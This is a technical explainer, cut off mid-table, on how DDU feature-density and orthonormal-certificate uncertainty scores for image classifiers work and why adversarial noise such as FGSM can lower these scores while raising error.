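# Why feature-density and one-class uncertainty scores can fall as adversarial noise raises a model's error

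## What does it mean for an uncertainty score to move opposite to error?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers often add an uncertainty score, a number that should be high when the classifier's answer is unreliable. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) and orthonormal certificates (OC) are two ways to compute this score. Both compare the network's internal description of an input with its descriptions of the training data, and both treat a poor match as a sign of missing knowledge. Adversarial noise, a small change to the input that an attacker computes to cause mistakes, can improve the match while making the answers worse, so the score falls as the error rises.

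### From an input to class probabilities

A classifier works in two stages. Its hidden layers turn the input x (3,072 numbers, for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels) into a shorter list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x). The last layer then weights and adds these features to get one number per class, a_c = w_c·φ(x) + b_c, and a function known as the softmax converts those numbers into class probabilities:

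p(c | x) = exp(a_c) / Σ_k exp(a_k)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss L, usually −log p(y | x), where y is the true label. This loss is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one.

On inputs like the training data, a softmax probability of 0.95 sometimes means roughly a 95% chance of being right. But the softmax always divides a total of 1 among the listed classes, so a network trained on cats and dogs divides it between those two even for a picture of a bicycle. If the bicycle's features happen to favour one class strongly, that class's probability comes out near 1. Networks can also be confidently wrong on familiar kinds of picture. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two test photographs that the network EfficientNet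 misclassifies, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% probability and the other as "stone wall" with 88%. The probabilities are also inconsistent on unfamiliar inputs. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, compared networks trained on the same data and found that the spread of the class probabilities for the same unfamiliar input could be narrow, wide or anything in between. This is the main reason for wanting a separate uncertainty score.

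### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman use two questions to explain the two kinds of uncertainty. The first is whether a coin will land heads or tails. Nobody can do better than even odds, however many tosses they have watched. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity and which more data cannot reduce. The second is whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili is just as unsure about this as about the coin, but can find the answer in a dictionary. This uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from what a person or model has not yet learned.

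In handwritten digit classification, a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 causes aleatoric uncertainty, while a writing style missing from the training data causes epistemic uncertainty. Collecting more examples helps only with the unfamiliar style, so people who build such systems want to measure epistemic uncertainty separately.

DDU treats a low density of training features around φ(x) as epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues justify this by noting that adding an unfamiliar input to the training set raises the density around it and lowers its score, as should happen with a measure of reducible uncertainty. *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, 2018) introduced orthonormal certificates, which are functions trained to output zero on all training features, so that a non-zero output signals an unfamiliar input. Here, OC always means orthonormal certificates,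 which belong to the wider family of one-class methods. These methods learn only what training inputs look like and score new inputs by how badly they fit. DDU and OC are both input-based scores, meaning that they depend on where the input or its features lie and are calculated without checking whether the prediction is right.

### Shifted inputs and attacked inputs

Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one from an entirely different source, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

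A shift in the inputs need not cause errors. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that separates two classes by a single number. When the inputs shift, the classifier still does well if its training data covered the region around the boundary between the classes, but it does badly if the training data missed that region and the new inputs fall there. A score that measures only distance from the training data can be equally high in both cases.

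Noise is a change to an input that leaves its true label alone. Random noise nudges each pixel by chance, while adversarial noise nudges each pixel in the direction that raises the model's loss. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would grow if that pixel became brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each of these rates is positive or negative, so each pixel moves up or down by exactly ε, the attack strength. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within ±ε per pixel would raise it more.

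FGSM raises the loss much more than random noise of the same size because its changes to the pixels add up, while random changes mostly cancel. If the input has n pixel values and the loss has a slope of size m in each, FGSM raises the loss by about ε·m·n. Random noise changes it by about ε·m·√n and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. With 3,072 pixel values, the change from FGSM is about 55 times as large. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' observation that random noise often has almost no effect. With ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, their attack made one network for handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

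Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size, each time moving the result back to within ε of the original image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random starting points and saw the loss rise fairly steadily, then level off at similar values. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

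FGSM and PGD change the input to raise the loss L. Neither formula includes the uncertainty score, so any change in the score is a side effect.

### The reversal, stated precisely

Take a test set of N inputs with labels y_i, and let x_i(ε) be the i-th input after an attack of strength ε. Two averages matter, the mean loss and the mean score s:

L̄(ε) = (1/N) Σ L(x_i(ε), y_i)  and  S̄(ε) = (1/N) Σ s(x_i(ε))

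If an attacker always finds the worst allowed change, L̄ cannot fall as ε grows, because every change allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one. With FGSM, L̄ can fall because one long straight step may overshoot, but it normally rises with ε over the range that experimenters use.

A useful epistemic score should rise too. One reason to expect this of an input-based score is the hypothesis, examined in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018), that adversarial images lie outside the region natural images occupy, where the network extrapolates without constraint. If that is right, a stronger attack should move the input further from the training data and, if the features preserve that distance, raise the score.

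Some scores of other types do rise with error. In *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), a network that estimates depth from photographs also outputs its epistemic uncertainty, and both error and uncertainty rise as FGSM noise increases. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) gives a single-image example, using a score based on repeated runs of the network, each with a random part switched off. The clean image was classified correctly and had an uncertainty of 0.222. Two attacked versions were misclassified, with uncertainties of 2.454 at ε = 0.02 and 5.614 at ε = 0.03.

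The claim about DDU and OC is that S̄ may fail to follow L̄, and it may fail in more than one way:

- It may stay flat, so that the score gives no warning.
- It may rise and then fall, so that weak attacks stand out and strong ones blend in. An experimenter who tests only one small ε would miss this.
- It may fall throughout, so that attacked inputs appear more familiar than clean ones.

A reversal is a range of ε over which L̄ rises while S̄ falls. This includes the last two patterns but not the flat one. Whether one occurs depends on the network, the data and the attack. Scores that are not input-based can also fall as error rises. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) examines CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 16 datasets. On most of them, the entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, was lower for attacked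 images than for clean ones, even though the predictions were wrong.

A fall in the mean score does not show that most scores fell. If three images score 1, 1 and 10 before an attack and 2, 2 and 2 after it, the mean drops from 4 to 2 even though two of the three scores rose. The OC score is a squared length, so a few very large values can dominate its mean. The mean can also rise while most scores fall. A reversal for a single input means that its loss rose and its score fell. To learn how common such reversals are, an experimenter has to compare each image's clean and attacked versions and count them.

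### Measuring the direction

Experiments on this question often report AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the ranking is reversed. Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, trained a small network on five classes of everyday images and used OC to pick out photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.223, so the house number received the lower score in roughly 78% of pairs. With a stronger network, the AUROC was 0.792. The experiment involved no adversarial attack, so the ranking can reverse without one.

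Depending on the study, the "positive cases" used to compute AUROC may be OOD inputs, attacked inputs or misclassified inputs. Only AUROC for misclassified inputs directly tests whether the score follows error. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that the best possible score for OOD detection is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), where p_id is the density of familiar inputs and p_ood is the density of foreign ones. This ratio includes neither the model's prediction nor its loss, so a high AUROC for OOD detection is not evidence that a score rises with error.

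Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, sorts the same items by two quantities and compares the two orders. It equals 1 when the orders agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Applied to mean score and mean loss over a series of attack strengths, it gives −1 if the score falls throughout while the loss rises. A score that rises and then falls can be harder to recognise. If its five values, from the weakest attack to the strongest, rank 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, the correlation is only −0.3. Plotting the curve is safer, because that correlation looks like a weak relation when the relation is strong but changes direction.

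### What happens to a user who rejects uncertain inputs

Users of an uncertainty score usually set a threshold, accept every answer that scores below it and send the rest to a person. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) describes the premise of distance-based scores, which is that predictions are trustworthy near the training data and the model should abstain far from it. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz suggest setting the threshold at a high percentile of the scores on familiar data. At the 95th percentile, a user would reject about 5% of familiar inputs.

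Now suppose an attack lowers the scores. Some inputs that the user would have rejected drop below the threshold, so the system accepts more answers as more of them become wrong. The user sees fewer rejections than usual and has reason to think the system is working well. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) similarly point out that a model that is 95% confident in a wrong class gives false assurance, whereas high reported uncertainty lets a human step in.

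The outcome for this user depends on which side of the threshold an input's score falls. A drop from three times the threshold to twice the threshold does no harm, because the input is still rejected. But if the score stays flat just below the threshold, every attacked input gets through, even though there has been no reversal.

A score can also lose much of its value without reversing. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) includes results for a network hardened by training on attacked images. Under PGD, its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 54.7%, and the AUROC of its uncertainty score fell from 0.868 to 0.777, still far above chance. But the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds, rose from 3.4% to 23.4%. Most of that increase comes from the network making more mistakes, and a score that moved opposite to error would raise the rate further.

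## How do DDU and orthonormal certificates compute their scores?

DDU and orthonormal certificates (OC) both run the training images through a trained classifier once and summarize the resulting feature vectors. DDU fits one Gaussian per class, while OC finds a set of directions in which the features hardly vary. Neither method changes the classifier's predictions, although DDU places some requirements on the network's architecture.

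### DDU's density

Suppose the network turns each image x into h features, z = φ(x). For a class c with n_c of the n training images, Mukhoti and colleagues compute the mean feature vector, the covariance matrix and the class's share of the data, n_c/n.

μ_c = (1/n_c) Σ z_i

Σ_c = (1/(n_c − 1)) Σ (z_i − μ_c)(z_i − μ_c)ᵀ

π_c = n_c / n

Both sums run over the images of class c. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies within the class and how each pair of features varies together. The mean and covariance define a Gaussian distribution N for the class, and a weighted sum of these Gaussians gives the density at a new feature vector:

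q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

The score is −log q(z), which is large where the density is low. Fitting the density takes a single pass through the training set and needs no OOD examples.

Up to a constant that is the same for all classes, the logarithm of one class's term in the sum is

log π_c − ½ log det Σ_c − ½ D_c(z)², where D_c(z)² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

D_c is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the class mean in units of the class's own spread. A deviation of 0.5 counts as 5 in a direction where the class's features have a standard deviation of 0.1, but as 0.25 where the standard deviation is 2. Because a Gaussian falls off very fast, one class usually dominates the sum, and the score is then roughly half the squared distance to that best-fitting class plus a constant for the class. The sum runs over all classes and ignores the softmax prediction, so the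 best-fitting class may differ from the predicted one.

Earlier work had used Mahalanobis distances with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. Mukhoti and colleagues found that using a separate matrix for each class did better in every comparison except those with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles), the AUROC for detecting images from the hundred other classes of CIFAR-100 was 0.829 with a shared matrix and 0.913 with separate ones.

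DDU measures aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the softmax probabilities, −Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x). The user checks the density first and disregards both the prediction and the entropy if the density is low. If it is high, the user can use the entropy to distinguish a clear image from an ambiguous one.

Mukhoti and colleagues describe the cut-off for "low" density as the 99% quantile of the training data's densities, which presumably means the density that 99% of training points exceed. Anyone implementing the method may need to check the direction of the comparison. The preprint's pseudo-code stores the log density itself in a variable named epistemic uncertainty and flags inputs whose value is at or above the threshold. Taken literally, this would reject the most familiar inputs. The preprint's step-by-step algorithm has the direction right.

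### Feature collapse and the distance condition

A density in feature space can detect an unfamiliar input only if the input's features are also unfamiliar. Ordinary classifier training does little to ensure that they are, because the loss depends only on whether the features separate the known classes. A network that uses wheels to distinguish lorries from birds might give a shopping trolley the same features as a lorry. The trolley would then lie in a dense region, and DDU would score it as familiar. This mapping of OOD inputs onto the features of familiar ones is called feature collapse.

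Mukhoti and colleagues show the effect with three networks trained on Dirty-MNIST, a mixture of ordinary handwritten digits and deliberately ambiguous ones. They used each network's feature density to pick out pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.714 for LeNet, a small early design, and 0.890 for VGG-16, a deeper network without shortcuts between layers. It was 0.999 for ResNet-18, which has such shortcuts and which they trained with an extra constraint on its weights.

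Their remedy is to make distances between features reflect distances between inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues state the goal as a two-sided, or bi-Lipschitz, condition. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(φ(x₁), φ(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

where d is a distance and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound, which they call sensitivity, stops different inputs from landing on the same features. The upper bound, smoothness, stops a tiny change in the input from moving the features a long way.

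Residual connections and spectral normalisation are meant to bring this about. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + f(x) instead of f(x) and information that f discards can still pass through. Spectral normalisation limits a linear layer's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. During training, it estimates this norm and scales the weights down whenever the norm exceeds a chosen coefficient.

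The two choices together give a guarantee if the coefficient is small enough. Suppose f stretches distances by at most a factor α. Then the triangle inequality gives, for one residual block,

(1 − α) · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(x₁ + f(x₁), x₂ + f(x₂)) ≤ (1 + α) · d(x₁, x₂)

The lower bound is useful only when α is below 1. In the Dirty-MNIST experiments, Mukhoti and colleagues used cross-validation to set the coefficient to 3. A block of ResNet-18 contains two convolutional layers, so α can be as large as 3 × 3 = 9. The lower bound is then −8 times the input distance, which restricts nothing because distances are never negative. A limit of 9 would permit f(x) = −x, which makes the block's output x + f(x) zero for every input. The upper bound allows each block to increase distances by a factor of 10, so the eight blocks of ResNet-18 could increase them by a factor of 100 million, treating every shortcut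 as a plain copy and ignoring the other layers.

A smaller coefficient would restore a formal guarantee, though a weak one. With a coefficient of 0.95, α is about 0.90 and the lower bound is about 0.0975 per block. After eight blocks, the bound is roughly eight billionths of the original distance.

No coefficient can make K_L positive for all pairs of inputs. The last layer of a standard ResNet-18 has 512 features after pooling, and any continuous function from the 3,072 numbers of a small colour picture to 512 numbers must map some different inputs to the same output. At best, the condition holds among inputs that matter in practice, such as natural photographs. Even then, it may not hold for inputs that an attacker computes.

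The case for spectral normalisation therefore rests on experiments, which show a modest effect. With Wide-ResNet-28-10, a larger residual network trained on CIFAR-10, adding spectral normalisation raised the AUROC from 0.961 to 0.979 for house numbers and from 0.909 to 0.913 for CIFAR-100. VGG-16 stayed at about 0.89 for house numbers with or without it. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that the residual connections probably matter more. They also made two smaller changes to increase sensitivity. Standard residual networks shrink the image at several points by keeping only the top-left pixel of each two-by-two patch on the shortcut. Their version averages over the patch instead, so that every pixel has some influence. They also used leaky activation functions, which multiply negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

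### Why DDU does not classify with its Gaussians

The fitted Gaussians could also serve as a classifier, by asking which class's term is largest at z. DDU keeps the softmax layer for that job, and the reason is what Mukhoti and colleagues call an objective mismatch. The log-likelihood of a labelled feature vector splits into two parts:

log q(y, z) = log q(y | z) + log q(z)

A classifier should make the first part large, and a density estimate the second. DDU fits one Gaussian per class, which maximises the sum of the two parts. The parameters that maximise the sum generally don't maximise either part on its own.

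Three clusters of points in a plane, with 4% of the labels wrong, illustrate the conflict between classification and density estimation. A model tuned for classification reached a classification loss of 0.179 and a density loss of 5.30. A DDU-style fit gave 0.217 and 4.76, and a mixture tuned only for density reached a density loss of 4.71. To account for the noisy labels, the classification model's Gaussians have to overlap widely, so they fit the points' positions loosely. The conflict also appears, to a lesser degree, on real images. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussians classified almost as accurately as the softmax layer (95.9% against 96.0%), but their average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.1%, compared with 2.3% for softmax.

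This is a good argument for using two models, since each can then perform its own task well. But it also means the density doesn't account for the network's mistakes, because a misclassified training image counts towards its class's mean and covariance exactly as much as a correctly classified one.

### DDU's original results

Mukhoti and colleagues mainly tested OOD detection. They trained Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and measured how well several scores separated that dataset's test images from images in other datasets. The figures below are AUROC values averaged over 25 runs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. The ensemble's score is the entropy of the class probabilities averaged over five separately trained networks.

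| Training data and unfamiliar data | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.831 | 0.830 |

This was a strong result for a single network at the time. DDU roughly matched an ensemble that takes five times as much compute to train and run, and it classified as accurately as an ordinary network.

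A harder test used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside those classes, chosen because a classifier labels them confidently. With a ResNet-50, softmax entropy scored 0.514, close to chance. DDU scored 0.713, and an ensemble of three, scored by the disagreement among its members, reached 0.624. With VGG-16, DDU scored only 0.543, below the ensemble's 0.606, which fits the idea that DDU depends on the network's design.

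In all of these tests, the network must misclassify every unfamiliar image because none of its labels is correct. A CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, has no label for a house number. Most of the familiar images are classified correctly. Unfamiliarity and error are therefore correlated by construction, so these AUROC values cannot show which of the two a score detects.

The score can also be used for active learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled images, selects the most uncertain images from a large unlabelled pool, receives their labels and trains again. If the score identifies what the model has yet to learn, the model should need fewer labels to reach a given accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues began with 20 labelled handwritten digits and added five at a time. DDU reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels, while softmax entropy needed 245. An ensemble of three models needed 155 when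 images were chosen by the models' disagreement and 185 when they were chosen by the entropy of the averaged prediction.

DDU's advantage was larger when the pool contained 60,000 ambiguous digits and only 1,000 clear ones. Softmax entropy is high for ambiguous digits, so selecting images by entropy kept adding ones whose labels did little to improve the model, and accuracy peaked at about 50%. DDU reached 70% with 240 labels. This is some of the best evidence that feature density can identify reducible uncertainty, at least for unaltered images.

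Mukhoti and colleagues also tested directly whether the density rises as the training set grows. With 10%, 20% and 100% of CIFAR-10, the average log density of the test images was about −1,715, −1,290 and −325. On Dirty-MNIST it rose from about −2.7 × 10¹⁴ with 1% of the data to −1,279 with 10%. The 1% value is so extreme that it may reflect the fit more than the network. One per cent of Dirty-MNIST is 1,200 images, or about 120 per class, which is too few to determine a covariance matrix for 512 features. In the directions those images do not cover, the estimated variance is zero or close to it, so even a slight deviation produces an enormous distance.

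One of the original DDU experiments compared uncertainty with the model's errors in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph. Mukhoti and colleagues measured how often pixels with low uncertainty were correct and how often incorrect pixels had high uncertainty. DDU did better on both measures than softmax entropy, an ensemble of three networks, and MC dropout, which repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off. So density can carry information about error on natural photographs, even though its formula doesn't include error. DDU also took 264 milliseconds per image, compared with 876 for the ensemble and 1,577 for five passes of MC dropout.

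### Training orthonormal certificates

OC leaves the trained network as it is and adds one small linear layer on top of the features. The layer has k outputs, called certificates. Its weights form a matrix C with h rows and k columns, and each column c_j is one certificate, with output c_jᵀφ(x). Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz train the matrix by minimising

(1/n) Σ ℓ(Cᵀφ(x_i), 0) + λ · ‖CᵀC − I‖

The first term pushes all k outputs towards zero on the training images, with ℓ a loss such as the squared error. The second is a penalty with strength λ. It is zero when the certificates are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. The uncertainty score of a new input is the squared length of the vector of outputs:

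s_OC(x) = ‖Cᵀφ(x)‖² = Σ_j (c_jᵀφ(x))²

Without the penalty, the easiest way to output zero on the training data would be to set C to zero, which would make the score zero for every input. If the penalty fixed only the length of each certificate, all k of them could learn the same direction, making the extra ones redundant. Unit length also ensures that a certificate's output never changes by more than the distance the feature vector moves.

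Training the certificates does not use the class labels. The open-source library purestochastic first trains the classifier with the certificates frozen, then freezes everything else and trains the certificates with zero as the target for every image. Its score is the mean of the squared outputs, which differs from the formula above by a factor of k and so ranks inputs identically. By default, the library trains the certificates for zero rounds, so a user who overlooks this setting gets a score computed with random initial weights that were never fitted to the training data.

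### Which directions the certificates find

With the squared loss, the solution has a simple form. Take a single certificate c of length 1. Its average squared output over the training data is

(1/n) Σ (cᵀφ(x_i))² = cᵀSc, where S = (1/n) Σ φ(x_i)φ(x_i)ᵀ

S is the second-moment matrix of the features. Among all vectors of length 1, cᵀSc is smallest when c is the eigenvector of S with the smallest eigenvalue. The next certificate must be orthogonal to the first, so it is the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue, and so on up to k certificates. The certificates may be a rotation of these eigenvectors, but this does not affect the score. OC therefore keeps the directions that principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, would discard first, because PCA keeps those with the largest eigenvalues.

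If the training features lie exactly in a flat subspace, the certificates can all be perpendicular to it, so they output zero for those features and span part of the null space. In the published conference reviews of the Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz paper, one reviewer described certificates as vectors close to the null space or to a subspace with very low eigenvalues. Another pointed out that the method assumes the feature space is linear. If the training features lie on a curved surface, there may be no direction in which they all stay near zero, even if the surface fills only a tiny part of the space.

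A Gaussian example makes clear what the score can detect. Suppose the familiar features have mean zero and covariance Σ, and the certificates are the k eigenvectors of Σ with the smallest eigenvalues. The expected score of a familiar input is the sum of those k eigenvalues. For unfamiliar features with mean μ' and covariance Σ', the expected score is

‖Cᵀμ'‖² + trace(CᵀΣ'C)

Only the part of the shift μ' that lies along the certificates contributes to the first term, so a large shift in a direction where the training features already vary a lot leaves that term at zero. For this Gaussian case, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz prove a bound on how far the score is likely to be from its expected value.

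"Vary" here means differ from zero, because S measures squared distance from the origin, not from the mean of the data. A feature that always equals 5 has no variance but a second moment of 25, so training would steer the certificates away from it. The difference disappears if each certificate also learns a constant b_j, so that its output is c_jᵀφ(x) + b_j. The best constant cancels the certificate's average output, and the certificates then find the directions of least variance. When purestochastic builds one set of certificates for the whole network, it uses a standard Keras layer that includes these constants by default, so its scores can differ from the published formula's.

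### How many certificates?

The number of certificates can change what the score measures. Suppose k equals the feature dimension h and the certificates are exactly orthonormal. C is then a square matrix with CᵀC = I, which implies CCᵀ = I as well, and

s_OC(x) = φ(x)ᵀCCᵀφ(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x) = ‖φ(x)‖²

When the certificates form a complete set of orthonormal directions, the score is the squared length of the feature vector. The first term of the loss then has no effect on the score, because every such set gives the same total. An input with an unusually short feature vector would score as more familiar than the training data, whatever the vector's direction.

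It is hard to tell from Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz's paper how close their experiments came to this case. One passage describes k certificates on a k-dimensional representation, which is the square case, but the loss formula has an h × k matrix, which allows any number of certificates. They tried 100 and 1,000 certificates in their hyperparameter search. With 512 features, as in a standard ResNet-18, 100 certificates would leave 412 directions unmeasured, and 1,000 could not all be orthonormal because a 512-dimensional space holds at most 512 mutually orthogonal vectors.

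The penalty is soft, however, so the certificates need not be exactly orthonormal. If it is λ times the sum of the squared entries of CᵀC − I, and the loss is the squared error, the minimum can be worked out in full. With at least h certificates, the score becomes

s_OC(x) = Σ_j w_j (v_jᵀφ(x))², with w_j = max(0, 1 − m_j/(2λ))

where v_j are the eigenvectors of S and m_j the eigenvalues. Directions in which the training features are small keep a weight close to 1. Directions with an eigenvalue above 2λ drop out altogether. So with a small λ the score still depends on the training data, while a large λ brings every weight close to 1 and the score back to the squared length. One of the reviewers asked how sensitive OC is to λ, and this formula suggests that it can be very sensitive when there are many certificates.

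The scores can behave differently even in a network with only two features and two equally common classes, A and B. Class A has mean (2, 0) and class B has mean (6, 0). In both classes, the standard deviation is 1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. The eigenvalues of S are 21 for the first feature and 0.01 for the second, so a single certificate points along the second. The table lists each score for five feature vectors, where higher values mean more uncertainty.

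| Feature vector | Position | DDU, −log q(z) | OC, one certificate | OC, two certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | centre of class A | 0.23 | 0 | 4 |
| (6, 0) | centre of class B | 0.23 | 0 | 36 |
| (4, 0) | midway between the classes | 1.54 | 0 | 16 |
| (2, 0.5) | five standard deviations off, second feature | 12.7 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| (20, 0) | far beyond class B | 98.2 | 0 | 400 |

DDU ranks the five vectors in the desired order. One certificate detects the fourth vector, giving it a score 25 times the training average of 0.01, but misses the fifth. Two exactly orthonormal certificates detect the fifth but rank the others badly, scoring the centre of class B more than eight times as high as the fourth vector. The penalty strength λ determines where a trained pair of certificates would fall between these two columns. At λ = 1, the first feature has a weight of 0 and the score is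 nearly that of one certificate. At λ = 100, its weight is 0.895 and the score is close to the squared length.

The example also shows a weakness that DDU and OC share, even in the column where the scores work best. The point midway between the classes gets low or unremarkable scores, although a classifier is most likely to be wrong there.

### OC's original results and its relatives

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz tested OC on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which have ten classes each. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on half of the classes and used the OC score to distinguish test images of those classes from images of the other half. This is harder than telling animals from house numbers, because both halves come from the same source and share a style, background and resolution. As in DDU's tests, the classifier gets every unfamiliar image wrong, because the true class is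 not one it can predict.

One reviewer of the Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz paper observed that OC was usually within a standard deviation of the other methods. On house numbers, OC had an AUROC of 0.91, while two much simpler scores, the softmax entropy and the largest class probability, both reached 0.93. The reviewer also asked which loss the certificates used, since the code offered two. This matters because the eigenvector solution above holds only for the squared loss. The reviewer suggested tests across datasets to make comparison with other work easier, and raised the paper's rating after the authors replied.

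OC belongs to a line of one-class methods that is older than deep learning. A one-class support vector machine uses a kernel, a function that measures similarity between pairs of inputs, to draw a boundary around most of the training data while leaving a chosen fraction outside. The related support vector data description (SVDD) finds the smallest sphere that contains most of the data. Deep SVDD replaces the kernel with a neural network trained to map all training inputs close to a fixed centre a, and its score is ‖φ(x) − a‖². Like certificates without a penalty, Deep SVDD has a useless solution, because a network that maps every input to the centre has a perfect training loss but cannot detect anything. Deep SVDD guards against this by restricting the network's design, such as by removing the constant terms from its layers, while OC relies on orthonormality and does not retrain the network.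 With h exactly orthonormal certificates and learned constants, the OC score equals the Deep SVDD score with the centre placed at the mean training feature, since both are the squared distance from that mean.

### What neither formula contains

DDU uses class labels to group the training features, while OC uses no labels. After fitting, both scores are fixed functions of φ(x). Neither formula contains the last layer's weights or the true label of a new input, which is unknown when the score is computed.

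Suppose we rewire the last layer of a ten-class classifier with 95% accuracy so that each class's probability goes to the next class on the list. Every previously correct answer becomes wrong, so accuracy drops to at most 5%. DDU and OC compute their scores from the features, which have not changed, so every image gets exactly the same score as before.

If either score rises with error in a real network, it must be because training placed the inputs that the last layer gets wrong farther from the training features than the inputs it gets right.

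## Why can these scores fall while the error rises?

FGSM moves every pixel in whichever direction raises the loss. The score U depends on the same pixels, so it changes too. For a very small step, the two rates of change per unit of attack strength are

dL/dε = Σ |∂L/∂x_i|  and  dU/dε = Σ (∂U/∂x_i) · sign(∂L/∂x_i)

Every pixel contributes an absolute value to the change in the loss, so the loss cannot fall, but the score can rise or fall. A pixel raises the score if brightening it would move the loss and the score in the same direction, and lowers the score if they would move in opposite directions.

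Suppose an image has three pixels, with loss slopes of 10, 1 and 1 and score slopes of 1, −1 and −1. FGSM moves all three pixels by the same amount, ε, which raises the loss by 12ε and lowers the score by ε. If the attacker instead moves each pixel in proportion to its loss slope, the first pixel moves ten times as far as each of the others, and the score rises. Whether the score falls as the loss rises can therefore depend on the attack as well as on the network.

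If the two sets of slopes are unrelated, the terms of the second sum mostly cancel, as the effects of random noise do, and the score stays nearly flat. A clear rise or fall requires a systematic link between the loss and the score. The feature vector φ(x) can provide one, since both depend on the image only through it.

Let d be the rate at which the features move as ε grows. Near a cluster where class c fits best, the DDU score changes at the rate (z − μ_c)ᵀΣ_c⁻¹d. It falls when the features move towards that class's mean, with distance measured in units of the class's spread. The OC score changes at the rate 2(Cᵀφ)ᵀ(Cᵀd), so it falls when the certificate outputs move towards zero.

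These rates hold only for tiny steps. Suppose a clean image is a typical member of its class, and the attack shifts its features by m standard deviations in a direction unrelated to where the image sits in the cluster. As long as its own class still fits best, the DDU score changes by m²/2 + m·g, where g is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The score rises by m²/2 on average, but it falls for 31% of images at m = 1, 16% at m = 2 and 2% at m = 4. An attack that only moves features around their own cluster therefore tends to raise the DDU score, and a large fall requires the features to land in some other dense region.

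### Crossing into another class's cluster

DDU's density has a peak for every class, and the score doesn't indicate which peak an input is near. An attacker who pushes an input's features out of the true class's cluster and into a wrong one can produce an input that has high density but that the model confidently misclassifies.

A network with a single feature z is enough to show this. Two equally common classes have Gaussian features with means −3 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so the density is

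q(z) = ½N(z; −3, 1) + ½N(z; 3, 1)

The true class is the cluster at 3. The best possible classifier for these two clusters has loss log(1 + e^(−6z)). The clean image is at z = 1, on the side of its cluster that faces the other class, and the attack lowers z.

| z | Position | DDU score, −log q(z) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean image | 3.61 | 0.002 |
| 0 | decision boundary | 5.42 | 0.69 |
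| −1 | near edge of the wrong cluster | 3.61 | 6 |
| −2 | inside the wrong cluster | 2.11 | 12 |
| −3 | centre of the wrong cluster | 1.61 | 18 |
| −4 | past the centre | 2.11 | 24 |
| −5 | far edge | 3.61 | 30 |
| −6 | beyond the cluster | 6.11 | 36 |

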